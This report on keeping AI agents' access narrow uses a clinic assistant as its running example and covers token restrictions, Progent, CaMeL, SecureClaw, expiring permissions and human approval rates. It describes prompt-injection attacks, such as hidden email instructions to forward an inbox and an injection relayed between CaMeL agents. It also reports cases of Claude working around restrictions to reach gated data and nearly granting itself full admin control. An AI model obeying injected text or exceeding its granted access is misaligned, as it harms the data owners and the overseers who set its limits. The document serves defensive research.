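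Some tokens avoid this by carrying their restrictions with them. One kind, called a macaroon, uses HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a text into a short code. The calendar server has a secret key K and creates a token with the code

s₀ = HMAC(K, token number).

To restrict the token, its holder adds a condition and computes a new code, using the old one as the key:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "Dr Lee's calendar only").

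The holder then passes on the condition and s₁, but keeps s₀ secret. The server, which knows K, can repeat the calculation and check the result. Another agent can add a further condition in the same way, but it can't remove the first one because nobody can work out s₀ from s₁. The assistant can therefore give a helper a narrower token without asking the server for a new one.

Adding a condition to an access token works only if the server can check that condition. The server can compare a request with "Dr Lee's calendar only", but it has nothing to compare with "for patient care only". The assistant also still has the original, broader token.

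Least privilege also depends on how the agent plans to do the task. To send tomorrow's reminders, the clinic's assistant could read tomorrow's calendar or download every patient record and search for the right ones. A system that grants exactly what the plan needs would give the second plan far too much. Zhou and Zhang suggest that the agent should first look for a plan that does the job well enough with the permissions the user has already granted, and ask for more access only if it finds none.

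### Access by purpose

Purpose-based access control tries to limit access by the reason for a request as well as by the data requested. Database administrators label each kind of data with allowed and forbidden purposes. A phone number, for example, might be allowed for appointments but not for debt collection. Users declare a purpose, and the database leaves out any data not allowed for it. But users can declare a false purpose, as police officers did on Flock's camera network.

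*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes a method that instead takes the purpose from the user's current request. The method turns the request into a short-lived certificate that narrows the set of tools the agent may use. If the receptionist asks the assistant to find a free slot on Friday, the certificate need not let it send messages.

The certificate helps keep an agent to its user's request, but someone else has to decide which requests the user may make. If the clinic has already given the assistant access to bills and the manager requests a list of debtors, the certificate would presumably allow the list. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* also states that a certificate doesn't prove that later uses of the data fit the purpose.

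### A clinic's appointment assistant

Suppose the clinic's assistant has tools that read calendars, read patient records and send text messages. Its approved task is to book, move and confirm appointments. A year later, the clinic's manager asks it to list patients for debt collection. If its scopes are simply "read calendar", "read records" and "send messages", and the records include bills, it can do so without new permissions.

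The clinic could set much narrower limits:

| Limit on | Rule |
|---|---|
| Records | Only appointments in the next 30 days, and the patients who have them |
| Fields | Name, phone number, and the time and type of appointment |
| Actions | Book, move or cancel an appointment, or send one of the clinic's standard messages |
| Recipients | Only the phone number in the patient's own record |
| Data flows | Patient data may go to that patient, the calendar or the reception screen, and nowhere else |

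These limits would block most of the requests the manager is likely to try, but not all of them.

| Manager's request | Result |
|---|---|
| List everyone with an unpaid bill | The field limit blocks it |
| List everyone who missed an appointment last year, so that we can charge them | The record limit blocks it |
| Text tomorrow's patients to say they must pay before they come | The action limit blocks it, because no standard message mentions payment |
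| Text next week's patient list to the collection agency | The recipient limit blocks it |
| Save this month's names and phone numbers in a file for the finance department | The data-flow limit blocks it |
| Show me who is coming tomorrow | It passes |
| Move this patient to the last slot of the day | It passes |

The manager could compare tomorrow's list with the billing system by hand and have a debt collector waiting at reception. The receptionist needs the same list every evening to prepare for the next day, so no rule about tools can block the manager's request and allow the receptionist's. Moving a patient to an inconvenient slot because they owe money also looks like ordinary work.

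The limits block some useful messages. Because the assistant can send only standard messages, it can't tell a patient to skip breakfast before a blood test unless someone has written that message. The 30-day rule prevents it from contacting people who are overdue for a check-up. A clinic that finds this frustrating will be tempted to loosen the limits, perhaps for good medical reasons, but the looser limits may also permit debt collection.

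Software can enforce most of these rules before a call reaches its tool. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) describes a layer that checks who is asking, their role, the tool, its arguments, the destination and the number of recent calls. The arguments matter because a task may need only some of what a tool can do. In an example from *MetaPermit* (2026), an agent has to send money to complete a refund, and an attacker tries to make it put private information in the subject line of a tiny payment to another account. The system allows the refund and blocks the other payment, although both use the same tool.

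### Two harmless tools can produce a list of debtors

Suppose patients often ask the assistant what they owe, so the clinic adds a tool that takes one patient number and returns that patient's balance. The calendar tool returns the patient number of everyone with an appointment this month. Both are reasonable tools for a receptionist's assistant.

Together they can do what the manager wanted. The assistant takes 600 patient numbers from the calendar, looks up each balance and uses the reception screen to show everyone who owes money. It makes 601 calls, each of which is allowed on its own.

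The clinic could prevent this by limiting where a patient number may come from. The balance tool would accept the number of the patient talking to the assistant, but never one from the calendar. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called ToolFence that checks the origin of sensitive arguments this way. They also describe *Bounded Agents* (2026), which keeps a history of each session and rejects forbidden combinations of actions.

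Someone has to foresee the harmful combinations, though. Ten tools form 45 pairs and thirty tools form 435, not counting longer sequences. A daily cap on balance lookups would also help, but it has to cover all the clinic's agents together. If each agent may make 20 lookups a day, 30 agents can check all 600 patients in a day.

Another solution is to keep the raw data away from the model. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a system in which a gateway stores each sensitive record and gives the model a reference number and a short summary. At the clinic, the model might see only "P17, reminder due, Tuesday 10:00". It proposes sending a reminder to P17, and a policy engine approves that exact request. A separate program then checks that nothing has changed since the approval, looks up the phone number and sends the message.

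The model never receives the phone numbers, so it can't compile a list of them. However, the summaries reveal some information by design, so if they included balances, the model could still find the debtors. In 496 tests, protected data leaked in 94% of cases without SecureClaw and 3% with it.

### Progent's rules for each call

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping, for example to reach data that required a token or a fee. These cases are a good reason to enforce limits outside the model.

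The system Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) limits an agent's tools to one task with a list of rules about tool names and arguments. A rule might allow the messaging tool only if the recipient is Alice. Ordinary software checks every tool call against the rules and blocks any that no rule allows.

A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the task proceeds. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed:

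1. At first, the rules let the agent search only for that email.
2. The list says to summarise recent emails and post the summary on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model proposes rules for reading emails and posting on Slack. These expand the agent's permissions, so they need approval.
3. The agent learns the user's Slack name. The model proposes allowing posts only to that name, which takes effect automatically because it narrows the permissions.
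4. One email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if this fools the model into proposing a new rule, the rule would be an expansion and would need approval.

Progent tells the two kinds of change apart with a solver, a program that can prove statements about logical formulas. A change takes effect automatically only if the current rules already allow every call that the proposed rules would allow. The comparison itself doesn't use a language model, so a persuasive email can't influence it.

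Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data. Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little effect on the tasks the agent completed. On another benchmark, ASB, it cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, every expansion was approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded. Expansions made up 6% of the changes, so a reviewer would have had fairly little to do.

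*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantee is only as good as its rules, and that it covers tool calls but not what the agent writes. If the rules let the clinic's assistant read balances, Progent won't stop it from telling the manager, in an ordinary reply, who owes money.

### CaMeL's plan in advance

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, goes further by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the task. It uses two language models and a special interpreter:

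1. The first model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, then writes a short program for the whole task. It never sees the data that the tools return.
2. The interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. If the program needs to understand an email or a web page, the interpreter gives the text to the second model, which has no tools.
4. The interpreter labels each piece of data with its source and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. Before each tool call, it checks these labels against the operator's policies.

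An instruction in a patient's email, such as "send me tomorrow's list", can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads the email. The labels could also enforce the clinic's data-flow limit. If only the patient and the reception staff may read a phone number, the interpreter can block it from being sent to a collection agency.

This protection can fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had three CaMeL agents summarise job applications and send the summary to a colleague. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the applicant database. The first agent handled the text safely as data, but the coordinating agent included it in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and also sent the applicants' details to the attacker. An extended version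 of CaMeL that sends instructions and data between agents separately stopped all the attacks in their main tests.

The results for these systems come from different models and attacks, so they don't give a ranking.

| System and test | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Progent on AgentDojo | Fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | Little change |
| SecureClaw on AgentDojo | Fell from 31.5% to 0.6% | Completion fell from 70.1% to 60.8% |
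| CaMeL with teams of agents | Fell from 12.9% to 0.2% | Completion fell by 21.6 percentage points, on a separate benchmark |
| CaMeL in the *Agent-Sentry* tests | It blocked 99.3% | It kept 31.0% of the useful work |

The last row comes from *Agent-Sentry* (2026). In that paper's tests, CaMeL did reasonably well on older AgentDojo tasks but completed no tasks for three newer agents that handled software projects, daily life and shopping. CaMeL's planner couldn't determine in advance how data would move through those tasks.

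More capable models lose less performance with CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered task completion by 13.4 points for the two strongest models they tested, compared with 21.6 across all five. One of the two, GPT-5.5, resisted every attack even without CaMeL, though the researchers warn that stronger attacks might have succeeded.

These tests used no data-flow policies, the part of CaMeL the clinic most needs. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed only 18 of 48 AgentDojo tasks with its policies on. The paper's own agent completed about twice as many, partly because it lets operators define exceptions.

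CaMeL also takes a lot of computation to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that it needed about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output as an unprotected agent for a typical AgentDojo task. Plans become much longer when an agent operates a whole computer, averaging about 41 tool calls in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), compared with about five for AgentDojo.

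An appointment assistant is probably a good candidate for CaMeL despite these results. Its tasks are short and repetitive, so a planner can set out most of the steps in advance, and the clinic needs only a few data-flow rules. A general office assistant would be a worse candidate, because its users expect it to handle requests that nobody planned for.

### What if the owner changes the task?

Most of these tests treat the attacker as an outsider. Shi and colleagues explicitly assume that the user's request is harmless. Ma and Schmid tested SecureClaw against hidden instructions and against an agent that an attacker fully controls. A clinic's manager is an insider who has a valid login and gives the instruction openly, so Progent would write rules to carry it out and CaMeL would write a program for it.

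Standing rules can prevent this. Progent lets an organisation set rules that apply to every task, and a user's request can't permit a call that those rules forbid. The clinic's privacy officer could forbid the assistant from reading balances, and the assistant would then refuse the manager as it would refuse an outsider.

This protection depends on who can edit the standing rules. If the manager has the administrator's password, removing a rule may take a minute. The clinic could require a second person to approve changes, or have an outside company control the rules. Neither measure would stop the owners if they all agreed on the new purpose. But they would have to change the settings, and a log could record that on 3 March someone gave the appointment assistant access to bills. An inspector can understand that entry much more easily than thousands of typed questions.

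The rules can also become outdated even if nobody at the clinic changes anything. Zhou and Zhang point out that a tool may start sending data to another company while keeping the same name and arguments. The clinic would have to check its suppliers' updates as well as its own settings.

A system's success rate against hidden instructions is weak evidence of how well it resists its owner. Zhou and Zhang recommend also testing which unauthorised effects remain possible, even if the agent never produced them. At the clinic, a tester would get the manager's login and an hour to try to produce a list of debtors.

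## Do expiring permissions and repeated approvals keep an agent's access in check?

Expiring access protects well against stolen keys and forgotten permissions, but it does little to prevent repurposing unless somebody checks at each renewal what the access is for. Software now renews many credentials without this check, and people who approve an agent's actions one at a time accept nearly all of them. A clinic that has given its appointment assistant narrow tools therefore still needs a way to reconsider those tools as its staff, suppliers and goals change.

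### Credential, permission and data

An expiry date can apply to a credential, to the permission behind it or to the data an agent has already copied. Suppose the clinic's assistant reads the calendar with an access token that expires after an hour. Many OAuth systems also issue a longer-lived "refresh token", which the assistant can exchange for a new access token without asking the receptionist again, so the permission may last for years.

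If the clinic withdraws the permission, the assistant can't get new tokens. Its current token may still work until the hour is up, because some servers check only that a token is genuine and unexpired. The assistant also still has the list of patients it saved last month. Deleting the list won't help for long if the assistant still has permission to download it again.

People easily confuse removing an app with revoking its access. *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts* (2021) reports that participants were surprised that apps they thought they had removed could still reach their Google accounts. Google's page for reviewing these apps didn't show when each had last used its access.

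Access can also continue after a permission is withdrawn, if the program that held it has passed the access to another program. *Towards a certified reference monitor of the Android 10 permission system* (2020) uses a mathematical model of Android's rules to prove that this can happen on phones. An app that is allowed to read a resource can pass that access to a second app, which may keep it after the user withdraws the first app's permission. A clinic whose assistant delegates work to other agents would have to end those agents' access as well as the assistant's.

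### What short-lived website certificates achieve

Website security certificates are a good test of expiry because browsers enforce it on almost every site. A certificate links a web address to a cryptographic key, which lets a browser check that it has reached the real site. In April 2025, certificate issuers and the makers of the main browsers voted 29 to none, with five abstentions, to shorten certificate lifetimes in steps (CA/Browser Forum, *Ballot SC081v3*, 2025). The dates below come from DigiCert, a certificate issuer.

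| Date of issue | Maximum life | Average time left if someone steals the key |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | About 24 days |

(The last column assumes that the theft happens at a random moment and that the site uses each certificate for its full life.)

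A thief who has a site's private key can impersonate the site until the certificate expires or the issuer revokes it. Revocation is unreliable because the issuer has to learn of the theft and the revocation then has to reach browsers, whereas a browser can check an expiry date by itself. *We Issued Our First Six Day Cert*, from ISRG, the nonprofit behind the free certificate issuer Let's Encrypt, makes the same argument for much shorter certificate lifetimes. Six-day certificates would leave a thief an average of three days to use a stolen key.

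This protection depends on the site creating a new key at each renewal. If it keeps the old one, the thief can use the stolen key with the new certificate, which the site sends to every visitor. A thief who still controls the server can take the new key. Similarly, short-lived agent tokens help if a token leaks into a log file, but not if an attacker controls the program that fetches new ones.

Nobody could renew certificates by hand this often on a large scale, so software does it. The site's software requests a certificate, the issuer replies with a random value, and the software publishes that value at the site's address. The issuer checks that the value is there and then issues the certificate. By 2029 issuers will have to repeat this check if the last one is more than ten days old.

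The check proves only control of the address, so a site that used to sell shoes and now steals passwords will pass. Aas (2015), ISRG's executive director, argued that certificate issuers "make poor content watchdogs". Let's Encrypt once compared addresses with Google's list of dangerous sites, but according to a forum reply in *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware* it no longer does. The security company Netcraft had pointed out that such a check comes too early, since fraudsters usually get the certificate before they upload the fake page.

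Issuers are probably right to stay out of this, because an issuer that judged content could take almost any site offline. But the example shows that a short term achieves little by itself. A temporary law with a close to 100% chance of renewal each time it expires has a very long expected life, however short its term. If the clinic's assistant renewed its own access to bills every night, the login server would confirm that it was the same assistant, and nobody would ask why it was reading bills.

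Constant renewal also makes every user depend on the issuer. Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates for about two and a half hours on 8 May 2026, according to the security firm Encryption Consulting. An outage of that length wouldn't affect a website that renews its certificate weeks ahead, but an agent whose token lasts an hour would stop working if its issuer went down for that long.

### Phones that withdraw unused permissions

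Android phones withdraw an app's access to things like the camera, location and contacts if someone doesn't use the app for a few months, rather than renewing that access automatically. Google introduced this in Android 11 and began extending it to billions of older phones in December 2021 (Visontay and Jiang, 2021, *Making permissions auto-reset available to billions more devices*). Some apps managed by employers are exempt, and any app can ask its user to switch the feature off. Opening the app again doesn't restore its permissions, so the user has to grant them again (Google, *App hibernation*).

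Expiry and repeated approval are needed because people rarely remove permissions otherwise. *Stuck in the Permissions With You* (2023) found that developers had several reasons to add permissions but rarely one to remove them. Users also lose track of permissions. Prange, Knierim and colleagues (2024), in *I do (not) need that Feature!*, asked 132 Android users whether particular apps had particular permissions. When an app did have the permission, they answered correctly only 49% of the time.

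There seems to be no public figure for the share of withdrawn permissions that people later restore, which would show how often phones withdraw permissions wrongly. Prange and colleagues' data can't provide it either, because most of the withdrawals they recorded were probably the users' own decisions. Of the 808 withdrawals on newer phones in two weeks, only 32 affected apps that the owner hadn't used during the study.

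The nearest evidence comes from Google's Chrome browser, which withdraws permission to send notifications from sites the user ignores. Agarwal reports that this greatly reduced notifications in tests, with "only a minimal change in total notification clicks" (*Reducing notification overload for a quieter browsing experience in Chrome*). Buonomo, Li and Davawala (2026) report that this and several other measures together had cut Android notifications by more than 7 billion a day in 2026, as of August (*The multi-layered defenses that harden Chrome against abusive notifications*).

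People don't seem to miss these permissions much, but the evidence is Google's account of its own feature. Users also interact with fewer than 1% of notifications, so they had little to miss. Hospital staff might react very differently to losing access to test results.

Some permissions now end even sooner. Chrome, Firefox and Safari can all grant a site access to the camera or microphone for a single visit (Bruaroey, 2025, *One-time permissions are here to stay!*). The equivalent for an agent is a permission that ends with the task, which works better for occasional jobs than for daily ones like the clinic's reminders.

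### How often people say yes to an agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked its user by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. Its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gave a figure of 97%.

Many users also let the agent act without asking for approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users gave the agent full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow practically any command. Standing rules have no expiry date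 and stay in a settings file until someone deletes them.

Research on older kinds of prompt suggests that fatigue is part of the explanation. Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions list when installing an Android app. In 2015 Bonnie Anderson and colleagues scanned people's brains as they looked at security warnings, and found that visual processing dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared. Warnings that changed their appearance held people's attention better.

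### Are the requests simply sensible?

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the requests. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97%. Most of what agents do is fairly safe. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible, though Claude classified the actions.

People also seem to think about some prompts. *Websites Need Your Permission Too* (Harbach) drew on data from more than 100 million Chrome installations and a survey of 25,706 users, most of whom gave a rational reason for their decision. *Don't Interrupt Me* (Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which making prompts easier to ignore reduced refusals by 30% on average but approvals by only 5%, so people who wanted to say yes mostly still did. However, a website usually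 asks for permission once, while a programming agent may ask dozens of times in an afternoon.

To tell whether people are paying attention or just lucky, a researcher has to slip in a request that a careful person would refuse. Anthropic tested 1,053 paid testers this way, replacing the text of one prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command that never ran. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused only six commands that auto mode missed, so using both would have blocked less than 90%.

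Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers were working on practice projects and had nothing of their own to lose, so real users are probably more careful. But even if real users caught four times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss almost half.

Anthropic also found that experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. The company infers that they have moved from approving each step to watching the work as a whole. That is partly convincing, but users most often interrupted to correct the agent or add technical context, or because it was slow or doing too much, so they are checking the quality of the work. A clinic manager who asks for a list of debtors and gets a correct one has no reason to interrupt.

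### Larger reviews, other reviewers and logged use

One alternative is to ask people for approval less often but cover more each time. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Many of those rejections must be about how to do the work, not whether it is safe, but they show that people read plans. A plan also shows the purpose of a task much better than a single command does. The clinic's privacy officer could review the assistant every three months, using a list of its tools that shows who used each one and for how many patients. But a bad use could run for three months before anyone saw it, so these reviews can't replace limits enforced outside the model.

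Another option is to have a second model, rather than the user, approve actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, this model reads the user's messages and the action Claude proposes. It doesn't see Claude's explanations, so they can't influence the decision. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and the check stopped Claude from assigning a role with full administrative control.

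An early version missed 17% of the dangerous actions in a small set of 52 real cases. In most of those misses, it recognised the danger but treated something the user had said earlier as consent, which is function creep on a very small scale. For example, a user's request to "clean up" some proposed code changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

Like Progent and CaMeL, the automatic check follows the user's request, so it would presumably allow the clinic manager's list of debtors unless a standing rule forbade it. A human privacy officer could refuse the manager, but would tire like anyone else if they had to approve every message the assistant sent. It therefore makes sense to require the officer's approval only for new tools, new data and new groups of users.

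Renewal can also depend on whether anyone uses the permission. Mozilla's *Unused Permission Expiry* describes a feature in test versions of Firefox that expires site permissions only if the user hasn't interacted with the site recently. This removes unused access without bothering people about sites they visit every day.

Automatic expiry of unused permissions would need two changes to work for agents. First, the system should count requests from people, not calls from software. An agent can use a permission with no person involved, so a forgotten job that reads the billing system every night would otherwise keep its access indefinitely. Second, while lack of use is a good reason to end a permission automatically, someone should compare the log with the approved task before renewing one that people do use. Otherwise, if the manager ran the debtor list every month, that regular use would seem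 to justify renewing access to bills, even if it wasn't part of the approved task.

### When access lapses in a hospital

Letting access expire can do harm, especially when people need it rarely but urgently. *Android 12*, a blog post complaining about the automatic withdrawal of permissions, gives the example of a taxi app that has to be set up again just when the car has broken down. On newer phones, an unused app also stops receiving messages in the background, which would be worse for an app that warns of a medical emergency.

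An expired permission can shut down a large service without anyone deciding to stop it. In December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson's network software cut off mobile data for millions of O2 customers in Britain. An expiry can also remove a protection while the service keeps running. Before the 2017 theft of data from the credit agency Equifax, a certificate had expired on equipment that inspected network traffic. Encrypted traffic then passed through unchecked, which helped the thieves go unnoticed.

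Suppose a hospital has an agent that alerts doctors to dangerous blood results and drafts discharge letters. Since the spring, it has also ranked patients by how much they are likely to cost, although nobody approved this use. The agent's permission expires on Sunday night, and the review committee hasn't met. If the whole agent stops, a patient may die, so somebody will sign an emergency extension. Everyone knows this in advance, so they have little reason to finish the review on time. The extension will also cover the cost ranking.

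The hospital can avoid this by deciding beforehand what happens on Sunday night.

| Function | After the permission expires |
|---|---|
| Alerts about dangerous results | Continue for 30 days |
| Discharge letters | Stop, and doctors write their own |
| Cost ranking | Stops |
| New tools, data or users | Blocked |

Patients stay safe in this reduced mode, which removes the best argument for an extension. The mode also keeps up the pressure to do the review, since doctors will soon tire of writing letters. The savings clause for Section 702, by contrast, kept the entire programme running, and Congress lost its sense of urgency.

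Phones already use a mild version of this idea. *The Android Platform Security Model (2023)* explains that a phone unlocked by fingerprint will demand a PIN, password or pattern once every 72 hours. Some weaker methods, such as unlocking near a trusted device, stop working after four idle hours. The owner keeps access to the phone but has to pass a stricter identity check. The hospital's agent could similarly go from acting alone to proposing actions for a nurse to approve, as long as there were few enough proposals for the nurse to read.

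Hospitals often let staff override access limits in an emergency, known as "breaking the glass", and log each use. This is a sensible backup but a poor substitute for a reduced mode. Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg studied one hospital's access logs in 2006 and found that staff used overrides too often for them to be considered exceptional. An override for an agent should expire within hours, and someone other than the person who used it should review it the next day.

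The reduced mode needs an end date too, or it will become a smaller permanent system that nobody reviews. After 30 days the laboratory would have to phone dangerous results to the wards, and staff should practise this beforehand. The hospital should also choose the essential functions when it first approves the agent, because on the Sunday night whoever wants to keep the cost ranking will say that it is essential.
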